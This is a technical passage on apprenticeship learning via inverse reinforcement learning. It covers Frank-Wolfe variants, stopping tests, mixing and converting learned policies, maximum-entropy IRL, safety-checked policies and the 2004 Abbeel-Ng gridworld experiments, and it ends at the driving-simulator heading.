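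Wolfe proposed a different remedy in 1970, the away step. It moves the current point away from a bad policy, which shifts that policy's probability onto the other policies in the list.

In each iteration, the away-step algorithm asks the solver for a best response and also finds the listed policy with the lowest value under w. If μ_z denotes that policy's feature expectations, the algorithm compares

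w·(μₙ − μ̄) with w·(μ̄ − μ_z)

and moves in the direction with the larger value. Line search sets the step size λ, as usual. In an away step, λ can be at most α/(1 − α), where α is the bad policy's probability. The algorithm changes that probability to (1 + λ)α − λ and multiplies the others by 1 + λ. At the maximum λ, the policy's probability reaches 0 and it leaves the list, which is known as a drop step.

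From "go to C", the run in the triangle is now short:

| Iteration | Step | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | t after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Towards A | 0.600 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 2 | Towards B | 0.424 | 0.294 | 0.282 | 0.206 |
| 3 | Away from C | 0.590 | 0.410 | 0 | 0.014 |
| 4 | Away from B | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0 | 0 |

In the third iteration, the two values are 0.071 for moving towards A and 0.106 for moving away from C. The best step would be slightly longer than the maximum, so the algorithm drops C. The current point then lies on the side between A and B, and the next step reaches the expert exactly. According to *Conditional Gradient Methods*, Wolfe conjectured that, in general, the iterates reach the smallest face containing the solution after finitely many steps and then stay on it.

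An away step still requires the solver, because the algorithm has to compute what the best ordinary step would gain. This run therefore makes four solver calls, while max-margin makes two. The algorithm also has to store every listed policy's feature expectations.

Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi proved that away steps give a linear rate on any polytope, wherever the solution lies. Zahavy and colleagues applied their result to apprenticeship learning and obtained

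t² after N steps ≤ (initial t²) · exp(−ρN), with ρ = (1 − γ)²C²/(8k).

Here C is the facial distance of the feature polytope, meaning the smallest distance between any face and the hull of the corners not on it. For the triangle it is 0.707, the distance from corner C to the opposite side. The proof allows for half of the steps being drop steps, which may gain very little. No more than half can be drop steps, because the algorithm must add a policy before it can drop it.

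The rate depends heavily on the polytope's shape. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi calculated an equivalent quantity, the pyramidal width, for two standard shapes. With 64 dimensions it is 1/8 for the unit cube and 1/4 for the simplex, whose corners each have a single entry of 1. Using each shape's actual diameter instead of D, the bounds on the number of steps are:

| Shape | Tolerance | Without away steps | With away steps |
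|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 0.01 | 640,000 | 438,000 |
| Cube | 0.001 | 64 million | 589,000 |
| Simplex | 0.01 | 20,000 | 2,540 |
| Simplex | 0.001 | 2 million | 3,710 |

Away steps barely improve the guarantee for the cube at a tolerance of 0.01, but they improve it greatly at 0.001. A real feature polytope may be worse than either shape because it can have an enormous number of corners, and Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi conjecture that adding corners never increases the width. Zahavy and colleagues leave open the problem of bounding the facial distance using properties of the decision process, so a user cannot calculate ρ in advance.

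They describe their away-step method as the first apprenticeship-learning algorithm with a linear rate, but that description arguably fits max-margin better. Max-margin is the fully corrective version of the Frank-Wolfe method, and the 2015 theorem of Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi also covers that version, with a ρ twice as large because it needs no drop steps. Earlier proofs for the fully corrective version bounded the number of iterations only by the number of corners, which is exponential in general.

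Zahavy and colleagues compared the projection method with and without away steps on two small problems, with ten runs of each algorithm. The first was a 5-by-5 gridworld with one rewarding cell, from which the agent returned to the start. The second was a three-lane highway with two visible cars and features for speed, collisions and driving off the road. They ran 100 iterations on the grid and 50 on the highway. They used Q-learning, which learns action values from simulated experience, instead of exact planning. They estimated feature expectations from 300 simulated episodes on the grid and 1,000 on the highway.

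Away steps brought the learner clearly closer to the expert on both problems. The advantage grew when the researchers used more computation for the solver and the estimates, as expected if noise had been hiding part of the difference. However, they published the results only as curves and left out max-margin, the most informative comparison. The experiment supports adding away steps to the projection method, but not choosing the modified method over max-margin's quadratic program.

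### Preset step sizes

Another way to avoid the slow zigzag is to replace line search with step sizes fixed in advance. Wirth, Peña and Pokutta (2023), in *Accelerated Affine-Invariant Convergence Rates of the Frank-Wolfe Algorithm with Open-Loop Step-Sizes*, study step sizes of ℓ/(i + ℓ), where i counts from 0 and ℓ is a whole number. The sequence 2/(i + 1), counted from 1, is the case ℓ = 2. They prove that, under mild conditions, the error can shrink as 1/N² when the solution lies on a face but not at a corner. The distance then shrinks as 1/N, so the number of steps grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

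The triangle example shows why. After the first step discards C, the current point moves along the side between A and B. It can overshoot the expert by at most the step size times 0.849, the distance from the expert to the farther of A and B. Its distance from the expert after step i is therefore at most 1.70/(i + 1) and stays below 0.01 from step 169 onwards. Line search needs about 1,150 steps to get that close.

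This qualifies Zahavy and colleagues' preference for line search, which may be better over the first few dozen steps or with other experts. But for an expert on a face, the theory favours preset steps in a long run. *Acceleration of Frank-Wolfe Algorithms with Open-Loop Step-Sizes* (2022) credits Francis Bach with an earlier proof of the 1/N² rate that applied only in the limit. *Improved algorithms and novel applications of the FrankWolfe.jl library* (2025) describes software that includes preset steps and newer rules that adapt to the shape of the problem but may start slowly.

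### When the solver falls short

Suppose the solver's policy can score up to ε_RL less than the best response. The lead q over the expert may then be as low as −ε_RL, and the bound for one step becomes

new t² ≤ t² · D²/(D² + t² − 2ε_RL).

This guarantees progress only while t² is greater than 2ε_RL. In the triangle's third iteration, t² is 0.042 and the best response, A, is worth 0.071 more than the current mixture. A solver with an error of 0.071 could return B, which is worth the same as the mixture. The step size would then be 0, and the run could stay at a distance of 0.206 indefinitely.

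Ambainis and Lim give an iteration bound of order k/((1 − γ)²(ε² − ε_RL)) times a logarithm, and require ε_RL to be at most ε². Their proof drops a factor of 2 in one inequality and later bounds a logarithm from the wrong side. The stricter condition ε² > 2ε_RL is safer and follows directly from the one-step bound above.

For a tolerance of 0.1, this condition limits the error to 0.005 when the weights have length t. If t is 0.1, rescaling the weights to length 1 makes this limit 0.05.

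Small errors in the linear problems do not accumulate over the run. Freund and Grigas (2013), in *New Analysis and Results for the Frank-Wolfe Method*, prove that if each linear problem is solved with an error of at most ε_RL, the final error after N iterations is of order 1/N + ε_RL. Because this final error is half the squared distance to the expert, the distance levels off at around √ε_RL. An error of 0.0001 in every linear problem may therefore leave the learner about 0.01 from the expert, up to a constant factor.

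The solver can also be less accurate in early iterations, which saves computation when the weights are about to change anyway. *Convex Optimization without Projection Steps* (Jaggi, 2011) shows that the usual convergence rate holds if the error is proportional to the preset step size 2/(i + 2), with i starting at 0. The allowed error is 50 times smaller at i = 98 than at the start.

### When the target is out of reach

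The test t ≤ ε may never succeed when the target is an estimate. Suppose the expert in the triangle is really at (0.6, 0.4), but the estimate is (0.7, 0.5). The nearest mixture is still (0.6, 0.4), so a max-margin run finds exactly the right behaviour in its third iteration. But t is then 0.141 and cannot fall further, so a test at ε = 0.1 never succeeds.

Since the expert's true feature expectations lie in the polytope of attainable ones, the distance from their estimate to the polytope never exceeds the estimation error. A tolerance larger than that error therefore ensures that the run can stop. In practice, the error is hard to bound tightly. For 64 features, a normalized tolerance of 0.01 and 95% confidence, Abbeel and Ng's theorem guarantees sufficient accuracy with about 10 million demonstrations.

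The Frank-Wolfe gap gives a stopping test that does not require an attainable target:

G = w·(μₙ − μ̄).

The gap measures how much the best response improves on the current mixture under the current weights. For max-margin, the user first multiplies the unit-length weights by t. Freund and Grigas note that Frank and Wolfe used the corresponding bound in 1956. Jaggi recommends the gap as a stopping criterion because it is easy to compute even when the smallest possible error is unknown.

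To see what the gap guarantees, let p be the attainable point nearest to the target. The best response has the highest value under w, so w·(p − μ̄) is at most G. At p, the angle between the directions to the target and to μ̄ is at least 90°, since otherwise a small move from p towards μ̄ would bring it closer to the target. (If p is the target itself, no such angle is needed.) This implies

‖p − μ̄‖² ≤ w·(p − μ̄) ≤ G.

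If the run stops when G is at most ε², the current mixture is within ε of the best attainable point. This test comes one solve later than the test on t, because the solver must first return a policy and the learner must measure it.

With the displaced target, max-margin reaches (0.6, 0.4) in its third iteration, where the weights are (0.1, 0.1). A, B and the mixture are all worth 0.1, so the gap G is 0 and the run stops. The projection method still zigzags. In its fifth iteration, t is 0.248 and G is 0.044, and G first falls below 0.01 in the 29th. By then, the current point is 0.034 from (0.6, 0.4), although the test guarantees only that it is within 0.1. The gap can rise from one iteration to the next, as it does from 0.070 in the third to 0.083 in the fourth.

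The gap can also show that the target is unattainable. No mixture can come closer to it than t − G/t, which is positive whenever the best response scores below the target under w. In the displaced example, this bound is positive in the first iteration, because the target scores 0.74 under the weights (0.7, 0.5) and the best policy scores 0.7.

Stopping when t seems to have levelled off is less reliable. In the original run towards (0.6, 0.4), the expert is fully attainable, but a rule that stops once t falls by less than 10% in an iteration would end the projection run in the sixth iteration, when t is 0.139 and the gap is still 0.049.

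The gap also has a weakness, because it relies on the solver. If the solver wrongly returns "go to C" while the current mixture consists only of C, the gap is 0 and the run stops at its starting point. If the solver's error is known to be at most ε_RL, adding ε_RL to G restores the guarantee. The test on t does not need this correction, so a program can apply both tests and stop when either succeeds. If the gap test succeeds while t is still large, the user should check the solver and the estimate of μE before trusting the mixture.

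## Turning the list of policies into one behaviour

When a run stops, the learner has a list of policies and must still decide how to act. It needs a list because the solver returns one deterministic policy at a time, and the expert may not be close to any of them. In the triangle example, the closest deterministic policy is "go to A", at a distance of 0.566. This policy earns as much as the expert under the true weights w* = (0.5, 0.5), but under w = (0, 1) it earns nothing while the expert earns 0.4.

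Even a learner that knew w* could not get the expert's behaviour directly from the solver. A and B tie under w*, so the solver would return one of them rather than the 60–40 split.

Returning the most recent policy can be even worse. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) describes the 2004 algorithm as returning the best response to its final weights. With a tolerance of 0.45, the max-margin run from C stops in its second iteration, where t is 0.4 and the weights are (0, 1). The best response to those weights is "go to B", which is 0.849 from the expert, farther than any other policy in the triangle.

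### A policy for each reward or a mixture for every reward

As the minimax argument showed, the test t ≤ ε guarantees that some listed policy is good enough for each reward, and also that one mixture is good enough for all rewards at once. With all three policies on the list and t = 0, the triangle shows the difference:

| Weights | Expert's value | Best policy on the list and its value | Value of the mixture (A 60%, B 40%) |
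|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | A, 1 | 0.6 |
| (0, 1) | 0.4 | B, 1 | 0.4 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | A or B, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 | C, 0 | −0.5 |

The best policy on the list depends on the reward, so a learner that does not know the reward cannot tell which policy is best, but it can still use the mixture. A person who can recognize good behaviour may do better by choosing a policy from the list, because the mixture's value is an average of the policies' values and cannot exceed the highest of them.

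The first way Abbeel and Ng suggest finishing a run is for the designer to test the policies and pick one that performs acceptably, as they did in their driving experiments. For the expert that wastes 10% of its episodes on C, the matching mixture scores 0.45 under w*, while "go to A" and "go to B" each score 0.5. Choosing from the list can therefore beat a careless expert by more than ε, which the mixture cannot do.

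When the designer chooses the policy, the guarantee for every reward no longer holds, and the result depends on the designer's judgement. Someone who picks "go to A" when only the B-feature matters loses 0.4. The designer can also easily miss rare failures. If a policy crashes in 1% of its episodes, a person must watch 299 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash, or more than 9,000 for a list of 31 policies. Judging a policy by eye is still much easier than writing down reward weights, and the designer has to do it only once, after the run.

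### Finding the probabilities and shortening the list

If no person is available to choose, Abbeel and Ng solve the nearest-point quadratic program to find the mixture probabilities.

The projection method can instead update the probabilities as it runs, using the line that Zahavy and colleagues added. Each later step scales down every earlier share, so a policy that enters with step size λⱼ ends with probability

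λⱼ(1 − λⱼ₊₁)(1 − λⱼ₊₂) … (1 − λₙ),

plus the shares from any later steps towards the same policy. The initial policy has a step size of 1 in this formula. In the run from C, the four steps before the fifth iteration leave C with 0.400 · 0.706 · 0.831 · 0.910 = 0.214.

A long run can produce a long list of policies, but Abbeel and Ng note that Carathéodory's theorem limits how many are necessary. In k dimensions, any mixture of points is also a mixture of at most k + 1 of them.

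To see how to find the shorter mixture, suppose that more than k + 1 policies have positive probabilities λⱼ. Look for numbers cⱼ, not all zero, that satisfy

Σ cⱼμⱼ = 0 and Σ cⱼ = 0.

Suppose the mixture gives positive probabilities λⱼ to more than k + 1 policies, whose feature expectations μⱼ are vectors of length k. Then there are numbers cⱼ, not all zero, with Σcⱼμⱼ = 0 and Σcⱼ = 0, because these are k + 1 linear equations with more than k + 1 unknowns. Replacing every λⱼ by λⱼ − s·cⱼ changes neither the mixture's feature expectations nor the sum of the probabilities. The user increases s from zero until one of the probabilities reaches zero, then removes that policy from the list. Repeating this leaves at most k + 1 policies.

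Suppose a car's only feature is its lateral position, which is 0 at the left edge of the road, 0.5 in the centre and 1 at the right edge. Three policies keep the car on the left, in the centre and on the right, and a mixture draws them with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so the average position is 0.5. Let c = (1, −2, 1). The entries of c sum to zero, and so do their products with the three positions, so subtracting s times c from the probabilities changes neither their total nor the average position. Setting s = 0.25 gives the probabilities (0, 1, 0), and the car always drives in the centre. Setting s = −0.25 gives (0.5, 0, 0.5), and the car always drives on one edge or the other.

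Both guarantees still hold for the shorter list. Its mixture is at the same point in feature space as before, and under any reward its best policy scores at least as well as that mixture. A designer therefore has to examine at most k + 1 policies. If t is still positive, k are enough, because every policy with a positive probability then lies on the flat boundary facing the expert, and that boundary has one dimension fewer than the feature space.

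A 30-iteration run with 64 features produces only 31 policies, so the theorem doesn't shorten the list. With the 15 features of the 2004 driving simulator, it cuts a list of 31 policies to at most 16. The theorem helps most in long runs with few features. Zahavy and colleagues point to a procedure by Beck and Shtern (2017) that applies it during a run with away steps, so that the list never grows beyond k + 1 policies.

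### Converting the mixture into a single policy

An agent that follows a mixed policy has to remember throughout the episode which policy it drew. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, showed how to replace the mixture with one stationary policy, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. They consider stationary policies simpler to describe and a more natural way to prescribe behaviour.

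A common error is to draw a component policy again at every step, which changes the states the agent visits, as in the earlier corridor example. Suppose that the corridor has five cells with the start in the centre and absorbing ends, that γ is 0.5, and that the mixture gives "always left" and "always right" equal probability. If the agent draws once per episode, it leaves the centre at the first step and never returns, so its discounted count of visits to the centre is 1. If it draws at every step, it is back in the centre after two steps with probability 0.5, after four steps with probability 0.25, and so on. The count is then

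1 + 0.5·γ² + 0.25·γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.125) = 1.14.

The extra time in the middle leaves less time at the ends. If the reward is 1 at each end and 0 elsewhere, drawing a policy once earns 0.5 and drawing one at every step earns 0.286.

The correct conversion uses occupancy measures. The occupancy measure xⱼ(s, a) of policy j is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. If the mixture draws policy j with probability λⱼ, the converted policy chooses action a in state s with probability

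π̂(a | s) = Σⱼ λⱼxⱼ(s, a) / Σ_b Σⱼ λⱼxⱼ(s, b),

where b runs over all the actions. Drawing again at every step gives each policy the same influence, λⱼ, in every state. The formula also takes into account how often each policy reaches the state, so a policy that never goes there has no say in what happens there.

In the corridor, both policies visit the centre once, so the converted policy goes left or right with probability 0.5 each. Only "always left" visits the cell to the left of the centre, so the converted policy always continues left from there. On the other side, it always continues right.

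| Cell | Discounted visits, one draw per episode | Discounted visits, a draw at every step | Discounted visits, converted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 1 | 1.143 | 1 |
| Each cell next to the centre | 0.25 | 0.286 | 0.25 |
| Each end | 0.25 | 0.143 | 0.25 |

The two discounted counts that agree in this table agree in every decision process. The proof by Syed and colleagues starts from a condition that every occupancy measure satisfies, known as the Bellman flow constraints:

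Σₐ x(s, a) = α(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′), with x(s, a) ≥ 0.

Here α(s) is the probability of starting in s. The left side is the discounted number of visits to s, and the right side adds up the ways of arriving there. Since the constraints are linear, the mixture's average occupancy measure, Σⱼ λⱼxⱼ, also satisfies them. The visit counts under π̂ must solve the same equations with the action probabilities fixed at π̂. Those equations have only one solution when γ is less than 1, and the mixture's visit counts are a solution. Therefore π̂ visits each state and takes each action there as often as the mixture does, in discounted expectation. Feature expectations are sums over those visits, so they are also the same, and the guarantee for every admissible reward still holds.

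In the triangle, the conversion is trivial because the only decision that matters is in the start state, where the converted policy chooses A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Drawing a new policy at every step would do no harm, since the agent cannot leave A or B.

If none of the policies in the mixture ever visits a state, the formula divides zero by zero. If the model is right, any action will do there, because the converted policy never reaches that state either. But a real robot might be pushed into such a state, so the choice can matter. Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2022), in *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning*, give every action equal probability in these states.

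The conversion also needs each policy's occupancy measure, which has one number for each state-action pair. Syed and colleagues get these numbers from the linear program they solve to find a best response. In a large problem the user has to estimate them, and the estimates will not satisfy the flow constraints exactly. Kamoutsi and colleagues show that if non-negative estimates violate the constraints by V in total, the occupancy measure of the resulting policy differs from the estimates by at most V/(1 − γ) in total. At γ = 0.99, a violation of 0.001 can cause a difference of up to 0.1.

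Searching over occupancy measures also avoids the list. Kamoutsi and colleagues point out that the distance to the expert's feature expectations is convex in the occupancy measure but not in the policy. In the corridor, suppose the expert's discounted count at the two ends together is 0.5. "Always left" and "always right" both match it exactly, but the policy halfway between them, which goes left or right with equal probability in every cell, misses it by 0.214. If the error were convex in the policy, the halfway policy would match exactly too. Because the error is convex in the occupancy measure, a single convex program over occupancy measures can find a matching stationary policy.

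Kamoutsi and colleagues avoid having an unknown for every state and action by restricting the occupancy measure to a weighted sum of a few fixed vectors. They also penalize violations of the flow constraints instead of forbidding them. The amount of computation then depends on the number of vectors rather than the number of states, but the method can only be as good as the best policy those vectors can describe.

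### Averages that hide the behaviour

A mixture can match the expert's averages even though no single episode resembles the expert. If lateral position is the only feature and the expert always drives in the centre of the road, a mixture that drives along the left edge in half of its episodes and the right edge in the other half matches the expert's average exactly. Converting the mixture to a stationary policy does not help if the resulting policy picks a side at random at the start and then stays there.

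The features are more at fault here than the mixing. A reward that is linear in lateral position is either highest at one of the edges or the same everywhere, so it gives a driver no reason to prefer the centre. Adding the square of the position as a second feature corrects this. When totals are scaled to be averages over discounted time, the centred expert has 0.5 for position and 0.25 for its square, while the mixture of edges has 0.5 for both. The variance of a position is the average square minus the square of the average, which is 0.25 − 0.5² = 0 for the expert. Any policy that matches both totals exactly must therefore stay in the centre all the time.

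That remedy works only if the designer notices what is missing. The more general complaint is that many mixtures can match the expert and the 2004 algorithm has no rule for choosing among them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made this objection, adding that suboptimal demonstrations make mixtures necessary in the first place. (The triangle's expert shows that an optimal expert can also require one, if it divides its time between equally good options.)

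The missing rule matters when predicting what the expert will do next, although it does not affect the guarantee. Ziebart and colleagues, for example, wanted to predict routes from the GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh.

Their solution is to pick the distribution over paths that matches the expert's feature totals and otherwise has the largest possible entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. When actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a path is then proportional to

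exp(θ·f),

where f is the path's feature total and θ is a vector of reward weights. Paths with equal reward have equal probability, and the probability rises exponentially with reward. To find θ, the method repeatedly moves it in the direction of the expert's feature totals minus the learner's. The projection method uses the same kind of difference as its weights, but it discards the old weights at every update, while the maximum-entropy method adds up the changes. The result is one random policy instead of a list.

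In the triangle, suppose the expert wastes 10% of its episodes on C and so goes to A, B and C with probabilities 0.54, 0.36 and 0.10. The path to C has a feature total of zero, so exp(θ·f) is 1 for C, and the other two probabilities require

θ₁ = ln(0.54/0.10) = 1.69 and θ₂ = ln(0.36/0.10) = 1.28.

Both weights are positive and fairly close together, which is reasonable for an expert whose true weights are equal. The maximum-entropy model can fit an expert that makes an occasional mistake, whereas only w = 0 satisfies the inequalities from the completed max-margin list for this expert. For the original expert, which never goes to C, the weights grow without limit because any finite θ gives C some probability.

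Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on 7,403 held-out taxi trips. On average, the route it predicted as most likely shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. Maximum Margin Planning, a different margin-based method, reached 75.3%, and choosing the fastest route reached 72.4%. These results show that the entropy rule predicts routes well, but not how much worse an arbitrary matching mixture would be, because the comparison did not include mixtures from the 2004 algorithm.

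When actions have random outcomes, the 2008 method uses an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour. Ziebart's later form of the approach, *maximum causal entropy*, models the expert as maximizing its return plus a bonus for entropy. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls it a popular framework. Valko, Ghavamzadeh and Lazaric built their semi-supervised extension on the max-margin method in 2012, but later switched to maximum entropy. *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Audiffren, Valko and colleagues, 2026) calls the large number of matching policies a major disadvantage of the 2004 approach.

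Maximum entropy does not solve the problem of the centred driver, however. Suppose lateral position is the only feature and the car can keep to the left, the centre or the right. The highest-entropy distribution with an average position of 0.5 gives each option a probability of one third, so the car is in the centre in only a third of the episodes. The entropy rule avoids adding preferences that the data do not support, but it cannot recover a preference that the features do not record, such as this driver's preference for the centre.

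### Unsafe policies in the mixture

A policy enters the list because it is the best response to some temporary weights, and nothing requires it to be safe. In Zhou and Li's 8-by-8 gridworld, the expert's policy had a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe region within 64 steps, but all 10,000 demonstrations they gave the learner avoided it. The four features measured distances to the cells with the highest and lowest rewards. The 2004 algorithm learned that the goal was valuable but treated the unsafe cells like ordinary ones, and its policy had an 82.6% chance of entering the unsafe region.

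They found a similar problem in a simulated task in which a moving cart balances a pole. The safety rule forbade the pole to lean more than 20 degrees to one side while the cart was far out on the same side. After 2,000 demonstrations that never broke this rule, the learned policy kept the pole up for an average of 165 of 200 steps but had a 49.1% probability of breaking the rule.

Their remedy is to check every candidate policy with a probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates the chance of an event from a model of the process. The user sets a limit on that chance. The algorithm adds policies that meet the limit to the list. Each policy that exceeds it yields a counterexample, which is a set of unsafe paths whose total probability is above the limit. The algorithm then chooses weights that favour policies close to the expert and far from the counterexamples. The method needs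 a safe policy to start from and never returns one that exceeds the limit. In the gridworld, a limit of 20% gave a policy with a risk of 19.0%, and a limit of 5% gave one with a risk of 4.2%.

In the pole-balancing task, safety had a price that depended on the limit:

| Policy | Probability of breaking the rule | Average steps balanced |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 algorithm | 49.1% | 165 |
| Limit of 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
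| Limit of 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| Safest policy | 0% | 8 |

The safest policy simply lets the pole fall before the cart has moved far enough to break the rule.

Zhou and Li tested single deterministic policies, so their figures do not measure the risk of a mixture. A mixture's chance of an unsafe event is the weighted average of its members' chances, so if every policy on the list meets the limit, every mixture of them does too. But a mixture can also meet the limit when one of its members does not. For example, a mixture that uses the gridworld policy with the 82.6% risk in one episode out of five, and a policy with no risk in the others, has an overall risk of 16.5%. It would pass a 20% limit, even though a fifth of its episodes would very probably include an unsafe event.

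Converting a mixture into a stationary policy can change the risk. Suppose a route has two junctions in a row. Turning left at either one crosses a dangerous patch, and both turns at the first junction lead to the second. One policy turns left at both junctions and another turns right at both. A mixture that draws each policy with probability 0.5 crosses a dangerous patch in half of its episodes. The converted policy makes a fresh 50–50 choice at each junction, so it crosses at least one patch in 75% of episodes. The expected number of crossings is still one, because episodes with two crossings fall from 50% to 25%. A user with a limit on the chance of any crossing therefore has to recheck the policy after conversion.

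If the unsafe states have a feature of their own, matching the expert's feature expectations already limits the risk of entering them. An agent that enters an unsafe state within 64 steps adds at least γ⁶⁴ to that feature's discounted total, which is 0.526 at γ = 0.99. If the expert's total is zero and the match is within ε, the chance of entering an unsafe state within 64 steps is at most ε/0.526, or 19% for ε = 0.1. This holds for both the mixture and the converted policy, since they have the same feature expectations. Zhou and Li used ε = 10, which puts the bound above 1, so it doesn't limit the risk.

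A user can also keep a rejected policy out of the mixture by fixing its probability at zero in the quadratic program. If other policies can take its place, the distance to the expert does not change. In the triangle, excluding C from the completed list leaves the distance at 0, but excluding B raises it to 0.4. The learner then needs a new policy that goes to B safely.

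## The 2004 gridworld and driving-simulator experiments

Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm in two simulated worlds. In a gridworld, they knew the expert's true reward and hid it from the learner, so they could score the learned behaviour exactly. In a highway simulator, one of them drove in five different styles without writing down any reward, and they judged the learned driving by watching it.

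### A grid with hidden rewards

The gridworld had 128 by 128 cells, or 16,384 states, and each episode began in a random cell. The agent could try to move in any of the four compass directions, but 30% of the time the action failed and the agent moved at random. Abbeel and Ng divided the grid into 64 regions of 16 by 16 cells, called macrocells. Each macrocell had one feature, equal to 1 inside it and 0 elsewhere.

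Each region had a 10% chance of receiving a positive reward weight, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. On average, about six regions had a reward. All other weights were zero, and Abbeel and Ng scaled the positive ones to sum to 1. They discarded grids with fewer than two rewarding regions as uninteresting, which excludes about 1% of random draws.

The discount factor was 0.99, so a small reward nearby could be worth more than a large one far away. Without the noise, an agent that stays forever in a region of weight 0.2 collects 20 in discounted reward. If the agent needs 100 steps to reach a region of weight 0.5, discounting reduces that region's value from 50 to 18.3.

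No region in the 2004 grids had a negative weight, so the agent had nothing to avoid. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) warns that random rewards often produce grids with little structure, where an algorithm performs well just by finding the goal. Its own grids include a slightly better corner reachable only by a narrow passage beside a pit. The 2004 grids are less trivial than the warning suggests, because the agent has to weigh several rewards against their distances. But they can't test whether the algorithm learns to avoid danger on the way to a reward.

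### Max-margin against projection

To compare the max-margin and projection versions, Abbeel and Ng gave the learner the expert's exact feature expectations. They ran each version for 30 iterations and plotted the distance t, averaged over 40 runs. The two versions converged at similar rates, with projection slightly faster.

The plot may understate the projection method's advantage, because that method's t measures the distance to a single mixture of policies. Solving the nearest-point program over all the policies it had found could have lowered the curve but not raised it.

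However, the experiment did not test the projection method's main weakness, its slow zigzag towards an expert that mixes behaviours. The expert here followed an optimal policy, and value iteration normally returns a deterministic one, so a single policy could have matched the expert exactly. The experiment also ran for only thirty iterations, and the zigzag slows convergence mostly in later ones. The result therefore gives little reason to expect projection to outperform max-margin when the expert mixes behaviours or the user needs a very close match.

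It does show that clear convergence can come within 30 calls to the solver, far sooner than the theoretical iteration bound suggests.

### How many demonstrations the learner needs

In the second gridworld test, Abbeel and Ng estimated the expert's feature expectations from demonstrations, and varied the number of demonstrations from 1 to 100,000. They compared apprenticeship learning with three simple methods that copied the expert's actions, and averaged the results over 20 grids.

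| Method | What it learns from the demonstrations | Quantities to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Mimic the expert | The expert's action in each visited cell (elsewhere it acts at random) | 16,384 actions |
| Majority vote | The expert's most frequent action in each region | 64 actions |
| Stochastic policy | How often the expert takes each action in each region | 192 independent frequencies |
| Apprenticeship learning | The expert's discounted time in each region | 64 feature totals |

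Apprenticeship learning approached the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, far fewer than the copying methods needed.

The majority vote and the stochastic policy did better than mimicry at first, because a visit to one cell affects their behaviour in all 256 cells of its region. But neither reached the expert's performance. Abbeel and Ng explain that using the same action, or the same action probabilities, throughout a region is too restrictive to represent the expert's behaviour.

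An expert might stay in a rewarding region by moving right near its left edge and left near its right edge. The majority vote chooses one direction for the whole region, so its agent walks out on one side unless the edge of the grid stops it. The stochastic policy's agent wanders until it leaves the region. More demonstrations make the frequencies more accurate but do not remove this limit.

Mimicry has no such limit, but it needs demonstrations that cover nearly every cell. With 100,000 demonstrations, each cell is the starting point about six times on average, and the expert crosses more cells after starting. With ten, the expert may never visit most of the grid, and the agent moves at random in the cells it has no demonstrations for.

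The comparison counts only demonstrations. The apprentice also had the exact transition probabilities, so value iteration could find good actions in cells the expert had never visited. The copying methods did not use these probabilities. Being able to use them is a real benefit of learning a reward, but the apprentice's advantage would be smaller if the user also had to collect data to estimate them.

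Abbeel and Ng did not include a copying method between these extremes, such as a classifier that predicts the action from a cell's coordinates. Such a classifier could learn to move right in one half of a region and left in the other without an example for every cell. Their algorithm did much better than a lookup table and two very restrictive policies, but a well-chosen classifier might have narrowed the gap.

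### Scoring the best policy on the list

Abbeel and Ng measured performance by dividing the true value of the best policy in the final list by the expert's. Picking that policy requires the true reward, which an apprentice doesn't have. Neu and Szepesvári scored max-margin in a similar way and acknowledged that this made the method's results look too good.

The effect can be large, as the triangle example shows. After one solve in the run that starts from C, the best listed policy, "go to A", earns 0.5 under the true weights, the same as the expert, while the nearest mixture earns only 0.3. The 2004 score would therefore be 100%, while a learner that returned its mixture would achieve 60%.

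The mixture's value is the relevant measure for a learner that has to act without a designer's help, but Abbeel and Ng did not plot it against the number of demonstrations.

### Knowing which features matter

Abbeel and Ng also ran a version in which the learner knew which regions had rewards but not how large the rewards were. The learner used only the features for those regions and needed fewer demonstrations.

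With all 64 features, the learner also tries to match how often the expert crosses regions that carry no reward. Chance variation in those visits affects the weights as much as variation in visits to regions that do carry reward. By the theorem on sample size, reducing 64 features to six divides the number of demonstrations that suffice by about 15, at 95% confidence and the same tolerance.

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, provide a way to tell whether such a reduction is safe. They study a learner that does not see all the features on which the expert's reward depends. Their "teaching risk" is the largest true reward that any change of length 1 in the feature totals can produce without the learner noticing. If the learner simply lacks some features, the risk is the length of the part of w* that belongs to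 them, after scaling w* to length 1. When the learner matches the expert perfectly on the features it can see, its loss is at most

teaching risk × ‖μE − μ(π)‖₂,

where the distance includes the features it cannot see.

Dropping the regions with no reward has a teaching risk of 0, because w* is zero on every missing feature. Dropping the B-feature from the triangle has a risk of 0.707, because the true weights, scaled to length 1, are (0.707, 0.707). The mixture of A and C that matches the expert on the A-feature differs from the expert by 0.4 on the missing B-feature. The bound allows a loss of 0.283, which is the mixture's actual loss under the rescaled weights.

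In the gridworld, Abbeel and Ng could safely remove features because they had created the reward themselves. A user with a real expert would have to guess which features are irrelevant, and the reward lost through a wrong guess could outweigh the benefit of needing fewer demonstrations.

### The driving simulator

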